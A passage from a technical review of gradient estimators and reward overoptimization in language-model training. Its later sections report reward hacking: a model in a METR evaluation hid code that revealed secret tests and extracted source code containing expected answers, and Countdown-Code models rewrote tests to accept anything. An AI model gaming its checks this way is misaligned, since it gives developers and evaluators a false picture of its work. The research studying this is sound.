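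The method worked when the target model trained with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's update using past gradients, but failed with plain gradient descent. Thrush and colleagues prove that their reward approximates the true gradient for the generator when batches are large and learning rates are small relative to the number of steps. The proof assumes plain gradient descent, which failed in practice, but they conjecture that a similar result holds for Adam.

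### Which level has the gradient

Methods for training a world model on the return differentiate through the planner and sample the real environment. Two-level methods for language models divide the work between differentiating and sampling in other ways, and some recent ones apply the idea to RLHF. In ordinary RLHF, people compare answers from an early policy, and training against the reward model then changes that policy. The two-level version fits the reward model to comparisons of answers from the policy trained against it. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* includes a variant that also learns a safety constraint in this way.

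Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this is difficult. Write $J(\phi, \pi)$ for the reward that policy $\pi$ earns under reward model $\phi$, and $f(\phi, \pi)$ for the outer loss. The implicit function theorem gives the outer gradient as

$$\nabla_\phi f - \nabla^2_{\phi\pi} J\,\big(\nabla^2_{\pi\pi} J\big)^{-1}\,\nabla_\pi f,$$

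evaluated at the best policy for $\phi$. The inverted matrix contains second derivatives for every pair of policy parameters. For a model with 4 billion weights, it would have $1.6 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Zeng and colleagues instead use a penalty for falling short of the best possible reward, and minimize

$$f(\phi, \pi) + \lambda\Big(\max_{\pi'} J(\phi, \pi') - J(\phi, \pi)\Big).$$

This needs only first derivatives, which the algorithm can estimate from samples. The algorithm also adds an entropy bonus, which keeps the policy random and makes the inner problem easier to solve, and gradually reduces this bonus.

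The guarantee for the original problem is weak because halving the permitted error can multiply the number of samples needed by about 1,000, compared with 8 if the entropy bonus stays fixed. In the language experiment, which trained a small model to write happy tweets, the method beat comparable algorithms. This test is too limited to show whether two-level RLHF would improve a large chat model.

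Benechehab, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Rewards*, reverse the two levels. The outer objective is the likelihood of recorded data, which is already differentiable, and the inner level trains a model by policy gradient on a learned reward. For normally distributed data with variance $s^2$ and an entropy bonus of strength $\lambda$, they show that the best reward is $-\frac{\lambda}{2s^2}$ times the squared error, so the penalty is milder when the data are noisier. They tested the approach on tabular data and model-based reinforcement learning, not on text. It provides a reward where none exists, but it does not help a developer whose outer metric has no derivative.

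| Method | Outer level trains | Differentiates through | Samples | Needs a smooth outer metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiable planning | World model | The planner | The real environment | No |
| DERL | Generator of reward functions | Neither the metric nor inner training | Reward functions and whole training runs | No |
| Dataset Policy Gradient | Generator of training texts | The metric and the target model's training | Training texts | Yes |
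| Two-level RLHF (Zeng and colleagues) | Reward model | The outer loss, with a penalty for the inner level | The policy's actions | Yes |

Dataset Policy Gradient cannot use accuracy directly as its outer metric, so Thrush and colleagues used a further surrogate, the loss on the desired text. Another option is to differentiate the *expected* accuracy, which is smooth, and estimate its gradient from sampled answers. *GradAlign* (2026) does this to choose problems for reinforcement learning. It estimates one policy gradient on validation questions and another on each candidate problem, then prioritizes candidates whose gradients point in a similar direction to the validation gradient.

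Under simplifying assumptions, including pass-or-fail scores and no clipping, the validation gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of expected accuracy. Comparing gradients resembles the one-step formula for $\tau_i$, so the method can rate a problem by its likely effect on accuracy without a full training run for each problem. But the sampled gradients are noisy at both levels, and the method accounts for only one small training step.

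## Are backpropagated gradients more accurate than sampled ones?

Robotics researchers have found that pathwise gradients, which are computed by backpropagating through a simulator, can be wrong or too noisy to use even when the simulator computes every derivative correctly. On robots with many motors and smooth physics, however, this method can find good policies with far fewer attempts than PPO. Language-model developers may therefore have reason to learn from sampled scores even when they could backpropagate instead.

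### Jumps in the score

Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, compared the pathwise and score-function estimators on the same objective, the average cost of a task with normally distributed noise added to every action. The comparison is fair because the noise smooths the objective for both estimators. They prove that the score-function estimator stays unbiased even if the physics or the cost jumps, as long as the policy is smooth and the cost does not grow too fast. The pathwise estimator needs a smooth cost and physics without jumps.

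Their simplest counterexample is a step function. Let the score be 1 if $\theta + w \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise, where $w$ is normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected score is the probability that $\theta + w \ge 0$, which rises smoothly with $\theta$. Its derivative at $\theta = 0$ is the height of the normal curve at its centre, $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.40$. But every sample lies on a flat part of the step, so every pathwise derivative is 0, and their average is 0 with zero variance, however many samples are taken.

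The score-function estimate from one sample is $w$ if the sample scores 1, and 0 if it scores 0. Its mean is 0.40, which is the correct value, and its variance is 0.34. With 100 samples the standard error is about 0.06, so the estimate is noisy but usable.

A small increase in $\theta$ moves a few samples across the threshold and changes nothing for the rest, so the whole gradient comes from those few. The same is true of a pass-or-fail metric. If a robot throws a ball at a hoop, throwing slightly harder turns some misses into hits and doesn't change the scores of the other throws.

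In Suh and colleagues' experiments, jumps made optimization with the pathwise estimator fail, not just slow down. When the task was to throw a ball as far as possible past a wall, gradient descent with pathwise gradients got stuck where the objective was flat, while the score-function estimator found the best throw. In another task, a ball had to hit a pivoting bar and transfer as much angular momentum as possible. The pathwise gradient kept adjusting the aim to transfer more momentum until the ball missed the bar, and the optimizer could not recover. The score-function estimator stopped before this point because some of its noisy samples had already missed.

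### Small batches that seem precise

Many simulators replace each jump with a steep but continuous ramp. This makes the pathwise estimator unbiased in theory, but Suh and colleagues show that it can still be misleading in practice. They call the problem *empirical bias* and illustrate it with a random number that equals $1/\beta$ with probability $\beta$ and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 1 and its variance is $1/\beta - 1$. If $\beta$ is 0.001, 90 percent of 100-sample batches are all zeros. The average and measured variance of such a batch are both 0, so a researcher would think the estimate was exact. In the other 10 percent of batches, the average is at least 10 instead of 1.

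The step function behaves this way if a ramp of width 0.001 replaces the jump. The slope on the ramp is 1,000, but only about 4 samples in 10,000 land on it. Two thirds of batches of 1,000 samples miss the ramp and give a gradient of 0. The true variance of a single pathwise estimate is about 400, so the pathwise estimator needs more than a thousand times as many samples to match the score-function estimator's accuracy.

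Simulators of friction have this problem because the force changes abruptly when an object starts to slide. Suh and colleagues note that a narrower ramp makes the simulation more realistic but increases the variance of the gradient. Stiff contacts have a similar effect. In a task where one block pushes another over 200 steps, the pathwise estimator did better when the contact was modelled as a soft spring, and the score-function estimator did better when the spring was a hundred times stiffer.

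### Long rollouts

Pathwise gradients can also fail without any jumps. If a system's state is a single number that each step multiplies by a constant, $s_{t+1} = a\,s_t$, then the derivative of the state after $T$ steps with respect to the first state is $a^T$. After 100 steps, this is about 13,800 for $a = 1.1$ and about 0.00003 for $a = 0.9$. For a state with many numbers, the eigenvalues of the matrix of derivatives replace $a$.

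In this linear system the huge derivative is correct, since moving the first state by one unit moves the last one by 13,800. Nonlinear systems are harder because the derivative differs from one sample to the next. If its size grows by 10 percent per step but its sign depends on the noise, most of the samples cancel when averaged, and the gradient of the average can be small while their variance grows by 21 percent per step.

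Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, give a one-dimensional picture of this. They add a fast ripple to a shallow bowl,

$$f(x) = 0.1\sin(wx/\pi) + (x/10)^2 + 0.1,$$

and smooth it with normal noise of standard deviation 0.3. With $w = 100$ the noise averages the ripple away, and the slope of the smoothed function at $x = 5$ is 0.1. But the pathwise samples lie anywhere between about −3.1 and 3.3, because each one measures the slope of the ripple. Their variance is about 5, compared with 1.4 for the score-function estimator without a baseline. A faster ripple makes the pathwise variance larger still and leaves the other almost unchanged.

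Long simulations can produce such ripples through chaos, where tiny differences at the start lead to very different outcomes. Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018), in *PIPPS*, found this in a task where a cart had to swing a pole upright and balance it. They simulated 1,000 trajectories in a learned model and moved the policy's parameters along one fixed direction. The pathwise gradient was accurate at one end of this line, but its variance was about 400,000 times larger at the other. They estimated that the pathwise estimator would need about 400 million trajectories to give an accurate gradient there, while the score-function estimator needed a few hundred.

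Parmas and colleagues also checked that the objective itself was smooth in the bad region. They measured its slope by comparing average costs at points far enough apart that the ripples had little effect, and the result agreed with the score-function estimates. They argue that clipping large gradients cannot solve the problem, because the pathwise gradient's direction is also nearly random.

Metz and colleagues found the same pattern on the simulated robot Ant. The variance of the pathwise gradient grew exponentially with the number of steps, even where the average cost was smooth. Training through all 400 steps produced no useful policy despite an extensive search over settings, and clipping did not help. Cutting the backward pass into windows worked only for a narrow range of window lengths, and PPO easily beat all of these runs. SHAC's critic and short windows make its gradient less exact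 but reduce its variance, which explains part of its success on similar robots.

The score-function estimator does not multiply derivatives of the physics. Suh and colleagues bound its variance by

$$\frac{B_V^2\,B_\pi^2}{N}\cdot\frac{Hn}{\sigma^2},$$

where $N$ is the number of rollouts, $H$ the number of steps, $n$ the number of noise values per step and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. $B_V$ is the largest possible total cost, and $B_\pi$ limits how strongly the policy's weights affect an action. If the total cost grows in proportion to the number of steps, doubling the length of a rollout multiplies this bound by eight. For a pathwise variance that grows by 21 percent per step, going from 100 to 200 steps multiplies it by about 190 million. But the bound also grows with the number of actions, which explains why the pathwise estimator did so well on the humanoid with 152 muscles.

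### Combining the two estimators

A program that can compute both gradients does not have to choose between them. It can take a weighted average,

$$\hat g = \alpha\,\hat g_{\text{path}} + (1-\alpha)\,\hat g_{\text{score}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{v_{\text{score}}}{v_{\text{score}} + v_{\text{path}}},$$

where $v$ is the variance of each estimate. If the errors are independent, this choice of $\alpha$ gives the lowest possible variance. With a pathwise variance of 1 and a score-function variance of 4, $\alpha$ is 0.8 and the combined variance is 0.8, lower than either.

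Parmas and colleagues' *total propagation* algorithm computes such weights at every step of the backward pass. It can therefore use pathwise derivatives over short stretches of a rollout, where they are still accurate, and sampled outcomes over longer ones. Even where the pathwise variance for the full rollout was a million times too large, using pathwise derivatives over short stretches reduced the variance by 10 to 50 percent with 250 trajectories or fewer. The table shows how often each method learned the task in 100 repetitions. The angle cost permits swinging in only one direction, while the tip cost permits both.

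| Task | Pathwise | Score-function | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, angle cost, very low noise | 69% | 57% | 82% |
| Pole, angle cost, standard noise | 74% | 96% | 99% |
| Pole, angle cost, 16 times the noise variance | 11% | 45% | 40% |
| Pole, tip cost, very low noise | 44% | 36% | 54% |
| Pole, tip cost, standard noise | 15% | 28% | 48% |
| Unicycle, low noise | 80% | 47% | 94% |

The pathwise estimator beat the score-function estimator in all three low-noise settings. The score-function estimator relies on differences between outcomes, and with little noise the trajectories are too similar for their outcomes to differ enough. Mixing the two estimators worked best in five of the six settings.

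Weighting by variance fails on the step function, however. The pathwise samples there have a measured variance of 0, so $\alpha$ is 1 and the combined gradient is 0. Suh and colleagues therefore use the score-function estimate as a check. They let $B$ be the distance between the two estimates and $\varepsilon$ the likely error of the score-function estimate, and require

$$\varepsilon + \alpha B \le \gamma$$

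for a chosen tolerance $\gamma$. With a score-function estimate of 0.4, a pathwise estimate of 0, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, the largest permitted $\alpha$ is 0.25. The combined gradient is then 0.3, still too low but within the tolerance. If $\varepsilon$ alone exceeds $\gamma$, the method uses only the score-function estimate. On tasks with friction and with a paddle that had to return balls to a target, this mixture succeeded where the pathwise estimator failed, and it learned slightly faster than the score-function estimator.

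### A second look in 2026

Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*. Parmas had helped invent variance weighting, so they were partly testing his own method against a later one. They confirmed that empirical bias exists and that variance weighting alone fails near jumps. But they found that the later method's tolerance $\gamma$ had to be set separately for each task, with values from 0.005 to 100 million. With small batches, the score-function estimate was often so uncertain that the later method discarded pathwise gradients that would have helped.

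Their replacement, Discontinuity Detection Composite Gradient (DDCG), tests whether the pathwise derivatives are consistent with the scores. Leaving out an allowance for sampling error, the test is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\nabla f) \;\ge\; 2(1-c)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\sigma^2} - 2\,\lVert \overline{\nabla f} \rVert^2,$$

where $f$ is the score, $\overline{\nabla f}$ is the average derivative and $c$ is a constant that they fix at 0.3. If a smooth function's scores vary a lot between samples, its derivatives must either be large on average or vary too. On the step function at $\theta = 0$, the scores have a variance of 0.25, so the right side is 0.35 while the left side is 0. The test fails, and DDCG uses only the score-function estimate. For a straight line with slope 1, the left side is also 0, but the right side is −0.6. The test passes, and DDCG weights the estimates by variance.

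DDCG matched or beat the earlier method on its own tasks, and its optimization results were nearly the same for any $c$ between 0.1 and 0.9. It also needs fewer samples to detect a jump. In a simple linear problem with 128 dimensions, the earlier method's check needed about 65 times as many samples to reach the same relative precision.

Onoda and colleagues then asked whether bias matters on standard robotics benchmarks. They used IVW-H, which weights the estimates by variance separately for each time step and motor. It measures the variances across rollouts that already run in parallel, so it needs no extra simulation. They made the contacts harder by raising their stiffness tenfold for Ant and fiftyfold for Hopper, a one-legged robot.

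On Ant, IVW-H had the highest return, and ordinary variance weighting clearly beat both the score-function and pathwise estimators used alone. On Hopper, the score-function estimator beat the pathwise one, GIPPO, an established mixed method, failed to learn, and IVW-H again did best. On the easier cart-pole task, every method except the pure score-function estimator reached about the same reward. With the original contact settings, the pure score-function estimator also did worse than the mixed methods on Ant and Hopper.

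Onoda and colleagues tested Suh and colleagues' check for bias on the stiffened Ant and Hopper with values of $\gamma$ from 10 to 1 million, and it never improved on plain variance weighting. They conclude that variance was the main obstacle on these tasks and bias a minor one. The evidence is reasonable but covers only three tasks, and the results are learning curves without a table of final scores, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gaps. They did not run DDCG on the benchmarks. The result fits robots whose contacts act like springs, but a pass-or-fail reward would bring the bias back.

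### What carries over to text

A robot's score jumps at particular moments, such as when a foot lands, but the derivatives between those moments are still informative. In text, every token is a discrete choice, so the pathwise gradient is always 0. Variance weighting would give this gradient full weight because it has no variance. The robotics results can therefore apply to language models only after a continuous relaxation replaces the token choices.

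The temperature of the relaxation then has much the same effect as the width of the ramp in a friction simulator. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) notes that lowering the backward-pass temperature in straight-through Gumbel-softmax gives low bias but high variance. The gradient can still be biased, though. In the earlier example with the score $3z^2 - 2z^3$, the straight-through gradient is wrongly zero at every temperature. More samples cannot correct this, whereas on a continuous ramp enough samples eventually would.

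Giving the scorer soft tokens avoids that error, but it requires the model to process inputs it never encountered in pretraining. The safe temperature range can be narrow. *SofT-GRPO*, which samples soft reasoning tokens at a Gumbel temperature of 0.1, reports that training collapsed at 0.25 and attributes this to soft tokens drifting outside the space of ordinary embeddings. Softening the contacts in a robot simulation makes it slightly unrealistic, but the simulation has no pretrained network that can break down in this way.

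The warning about measured variance also applies to text. Nel measured a much lower gradient variance for straight-through Gumbel-softmax than for REINFORCE, but a low-variance gradient can still be biased. *Revisiting the Gumbel-Softmax in MADDPG* (2023) compared estimators in a game where four agents collect food on a grid. Gradient variance rose faster with an alternative estimator than with the standard straight-through one, yet the alternative earned higher returns. The paper suggests that the alternative's gradients were more informative, but calls the evidence "not definitive". Measuring accuracy requires a reference, such as the average of very many score-function estimates.

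It is less clear whether long answers behave like chaotic rollouts. Metz and colleagues point out that developers of language models can choose an architecture whose gradients behave well, while robotics researchers cannot change the physics. That works for pretraining, where the network processes known text. It is harder when the gradient passes through text the model has generated, because each token affects the next and the developer already has a trained network that is expensive to replace. Over 10,000 tokens, a gradient multiplied by an average of 1.001 per token grows by a factor of about 22,000, and one multiplied by 0.999 shrinks to about 0.00005 of its original size.

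Recurrent networks feed their own state back at every step, which can make backpropagated gradients explode. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) explains that this can happen when a small change moves the network across a boundary between two kinds of long-run behaviour. *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (2021) proves that the gradients must diverge if the network's long-run behaviour is chaotic. An early token can also change the rest of an answer, for instance by committing a proof to one method. This alone does not show how fast the derivatives grow in a relaxed language model, and GRADE's 64 tokens are too few to settle it.

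The score-function estimator's problem is more predictable, because its noise grows with the length of the answer. In the earlier example of a pretrained model, the noise from token choices added up to about 7 over 100 positions, so at the same rate it would reach about 700 over 10,000. Ahmadian and colleagues found this noise tolerable, but their experiments used much shorter answers than today's reasoning models write.

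Mixing the estimators would be harder for text than for robots. Weighting by variance would favour a relaxed gradient that is precise but biased. Suh and colleagues' check could detect the bias by comparing the two gradients, but in a model with billions of weights the score-function estimate may be too noisy for a useful comparison. DDCG's test assumes normally distributed noise and a nearly quadratic score, and neither assumption fits a choice among tokens. A safer combination uses the relaxed gradient only to cancel noise, subtracting it from the score-function estimate and adding back its expected value. Like a baseline, this leaves the average estimate unchanged. It helps only if the two gradients are closely correlated, and it requires an extra backward pass.

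### The missing experiment

A direct test would train the same language model with both estimators, using a differentiable reward model, on answers of lengths such as 64, 500 and 4,000 tokens. Each method would need its own tuned learning rate. Both would also need the same total computing time, because a relaxed gradient takes more computation per answer.

The comparison should also hold the KL divergence from the starting model equal, or a method could score higher just by moving further from that model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the largest reward gain possible for a given divergence. It finds that PPO and GRPO fall well short of this limit on safety and summarization, while picking the best of several sampled answers comes close. The same limit could show how much a better gradient could improve on current training.

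Finally, people or a model that played no part in training would have to judge the answers. Nel's appears to be the closest published test, but it used only short answers and had neither the equal divergence nor the independent judge.

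## Does a higher training score mean a better final evaluation?

In 2016, Google trained a translation system directly on BLEU. BLEU can't be differentiated, but sampling translations and scoring them was enough to raise it. When people compared the new translations with the old ones, they didn't prefer the new ones.

### Higher BLEU, same human ratings

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes networks that Google first trained to predict the next word on 36 million English-French sentence pairs, then refined by reinforcement learning on a sentence-level version of BLEU. The average test score of eight models rose from 38.95 to 39.92 after refinement. For English-German, the average fell from 24.67 to 24.60, even though BLEU on the development set rose by about 0.4.

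For the human test, Google combined eight English-French models into one system. Raters fluent in both languages scored translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

| Translations | BLEU | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
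| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

The paper offers three possible reasons: 500 sentences may be too few, the gain in BLEU was small, and BLEU may not match what people value. From the phrase-based system to the first neural one, human ratings rose by about 0.18 points per BLEU point. At that rate, another 0.81 BLEU should have added about 0.14. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 1, the difference between two averages of 500 ratings has a standard error of about 0.06, so a gain of that size would probably have shown up in the ratings. BLEU may therefore have been a fair guide for comparing two kinds of system but a poor one once a system was trained on it. Google left reinforcement learning out of its next experiments, which used production data.

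### Measuring overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied how the real objective changes as training raises a policy's score on a surrogate. Collecting human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs.

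They then optimized a policy against each proxy with two methods, PPO and *best-of-n sampling*, and recorded both scores. In best-of-n sampling, a program draws $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, without changing the policy's weights.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold score:

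$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gain, and $\beta$ describes how strongly the proxy's errors lower the score later. For example, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the best-of-n score peaks at $d = 2$ and returns to its starting value at $d = 4$. The divergence of best-of-n sampling is $\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$, so the peak corresponds to about 150 samples per prompt. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it still held when they increased $n$ to 60,000.

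Random errors in the proxy cannot explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance. On average, half of any gain in the proxy score is then noise, so the gold score rises half as fast as the proxy score but never drops. For it to drop, the relation between the two scores must change as the policy moves away from the answers the proxy was trained on. For example, the proxy may have learned that longer answers are better, which is true only up to a certain length.

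Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than guessing. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same divergence.

The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. The formula for reinforcement learning also fit these methods' win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

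Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one, based on a simple selection problem. The best of $N$ independent draws from a normal distribution lies roughly $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the average. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ answers, so it cannot lead a policy to anything better than the best of those. If $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the true reward, and $p$ the share of answers that are relevant to any one prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

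$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

With $p = 0.01$, the logarithm is 6.9 for 50,000 comparisons and 13.8 for 50 million. A thousand times more data raises the limit by only 41 percent and justifies roughly doubling the permitted divergence. Diverging further than the data justify gains nothing in this model and risks overoptimization.

They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score closely followed the square root of $\log M$, with $R^2$ between 0.95 and 0.99. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ itself fit about as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact curve. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, without training a policy or asking people to judge the answers.

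### An accurate scorer can still teach slowly

Even if a proxy's errors cause the decline, picking the most accurate reward model available can still fail. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that accuracy on pairs of answers doesn't measure how far apart the scores are.

In the example with three equally likely tokens, scores of 1, 0 and 0 gave a gradient of 2/9 for A's logit. Scores of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.50 rank the tokens in the same order, but the gradient is a hundred times smaller. Multiplying every score by 100 would bring it back to 2/9. Standardizing a reward model's scores helps less if the wide gaps are between answers that the policy almost never writes, because the likely answers still get nearly equal scores.

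Razin and colleagues measure how much scores differ across the current policy's answers with the *reward variance*, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. They prove that the training time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. The bound holds for both the reward model's score and the true reward.

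The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps, so the delay does not come from sampling noise, and a better gradient estimator would not remove it.

A second theorem shows that, for simplified policies with a separate logit for every possible answer, a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can be arbitrarily slower at raising the true reward than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model can be faster if it scores one good answer far above all the others. A third theorem shows that the better of two reward models can depend on the policy, since a model may separate one policy's likely answers well but barely separate another's.

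In their main experiment, they trained Pythia-2.8B with RLOO and used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from the UltraFeedback dataset. A sixth reward function kept the true reward's ranking but moved the scores closer together. The table leaves out two of the mixtures.

| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on recorded answers |
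|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy trained on recorded answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True ranking, scores squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies did. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on recorded answers. The average of the two had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward functions, one of them designed to demonstrate the effect, so they show that the effect can occur but not how large it usually is.

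In the first couple of passes, training on a proxy worked even better than training on the true reward. Similarly, in the earlier search for reward formulas, a substitute led to more successes than a reward for success. But with longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under a proxy, and sometimes fell. Among four publicly available reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's score the most, but the model was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise as much. Variance mainly affects how quickly a policy improves at first, while accuracy mainly affects how long the improvement lasts.

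### Tests that reject correct work

Scorers that are not learned can also go wrong. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems drawn from issues in open-source Python projects. A model must change the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. Experts screened the problems in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. In 35.5 percent of the problems, the tests required implementation details that were not in the task description. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. One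 problem describes a single bug, but its tests also cover two others that the original programmer fixed at the same time.

The auditors looked only at problems that were hard for o3, so the rate for the whole benchmark is lower. But 59.4 percent of the 138 audited problems is 82, or about 16 percent of all 500 problems in the benchmark. If none of these could be solved fairly, a perfect programmer would score about 84 percent, and the best published score was 80.9 percent.

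Some models still passed flawed problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included remembered details from the software's release notes. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training and stopped reporting them.

The same flaws would distort training. If every answer in a GRPO group fixes the bug but uses the wrong function name, all of them score 0 and the policy learns nothing from them. If one answer uses the expected name, training reinforces that name.

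### Tests that accept cheating

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran into the opposite error when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It counts a success as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a forbidden strategy. In its intermediate submissions for one task, the model hid code that revealed information about the secret tests. On another task, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

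| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

The first and last figures differ by a factor of more than 20, although they describe the same attempts. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust, and notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The evaluation also doesn't show where the behaviour came from. Finding that out requires training models on tests and comparing the test results with a correct score that training never uses.

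*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) defines a training reward and a true reward for the number puzzle Countdown. The model receives one file that states the puzzle and another that tests the solution, and it can change both. The training reward is 1 if the tests pass, but the true reward is 1 only if the expression uses the original numbers correctly and reaches the original target.

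Of eight models trained with GRPO, six got better at the puzzle and two learned to cheat. Qwen2.5-3B cheated on about 60 percent of problems by changing the target to a number it could reach.

The researchers then took models that had not cheated and gave them ordinary fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, using 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the tests, including the 1.2 percent (fewer than 200) that passed by cheating. After this, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B learned to cheat on most problems during reinforcement learning. The final Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96 percent of problems, nearly always by rewriting the test to accept anything. Some models stopped using correct methods they had already mastered. Llama-3.1-8B still did not cheat. The cheating also carried over to HumanEval, a different set of programming problems.

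Training on flawed tests doesn't always lower the final score much. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 short programming tasks, using either their original tests, about three per task, or a stricter set of about a hundred. He registered the analysis in advance and ran five seeds of 400 steps. Many programs passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones, which inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. A review found that about half of these programs were actually wrong. Yet on new tasks, the models trained with the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75.

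The share of wrongly accepted programs was as high in the first training steps as it was later, and the untrained model wrote the same wrong programs. Zhang concludes that the tests rewarded mistakes the model was already making rather than teaching it to exploit them, but limits this conclusion to small models and short training.

The two results may differ because rewriting the test is a shortcut that a model can learn and use on every Countdown problem, whereas a missing test case lets through one particular wrong program on one particular task. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) fits this explanation. It asked models to infer a rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east", from examples. Models trained with a checker that only looked at those examples learned to list the answer for each train, a shortcut that works on any such problem. Training with a checker that also tried the answer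 on logically equivalent problems eliminated the shortcut.

### Does a direct gradient make exploitation worse?

None of these experiments backpropagated from the scorer to the policy, so a missing derivative does not protect against a bad score. It is less clear whether having the derivative makes matters worse. One view is that it does, because the gradient pushes the policy directly towards whatever the reward model overrates. Another is that the harm depends only on how far the policy moves, so a direct gradient does the same damage in fewer steps, and a developer can avoid it by stopping sooner.

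Gao and colleagues provide some support for the second view. Best-of-n sampling overoptimized even though it uses no gradient. When they varied the strength of the KL penalty in PPO, the gold score depended only on the KL divergence the policy had reached.

PPO needed far more divergence from the initial policy than best-of-n sampling did, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. A policy can change in ways that affect neither score, and these changes also count towards the divergence. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though PPO reached a somewhat higher peak. The increase in the proxy score is therefore a better predictor of harm than the divergence.

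The output of image models collapsed under both kinds of training, but sooner with backpropagation, which also fits the idea that a direct gradient mainly saves time. The evidence is missing for text because Nel's comparison had no independent judge.

Direct gradients may still find different errors than sampling does. Sampling can only reinforce an exploit that the policy sometimes writes, and most of the models in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment seldom or never used the exploit until they were given a few examples. A backpropagated gradient can raise the probability of a token that was never sampled, using the reward model's derivative at points that don't correspond to real text.

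Plotting the gold score against the proxy score for both estimators would distinguish between the two views. The curves should coincide if the direct gradient is only faster, but its gold score should be lower at the same proxy score if it finds worse errors. Until someone plots these curves for text, the safest conclusion is that backpropagation gives developers less time to notice a problem.

### What reduces the damage

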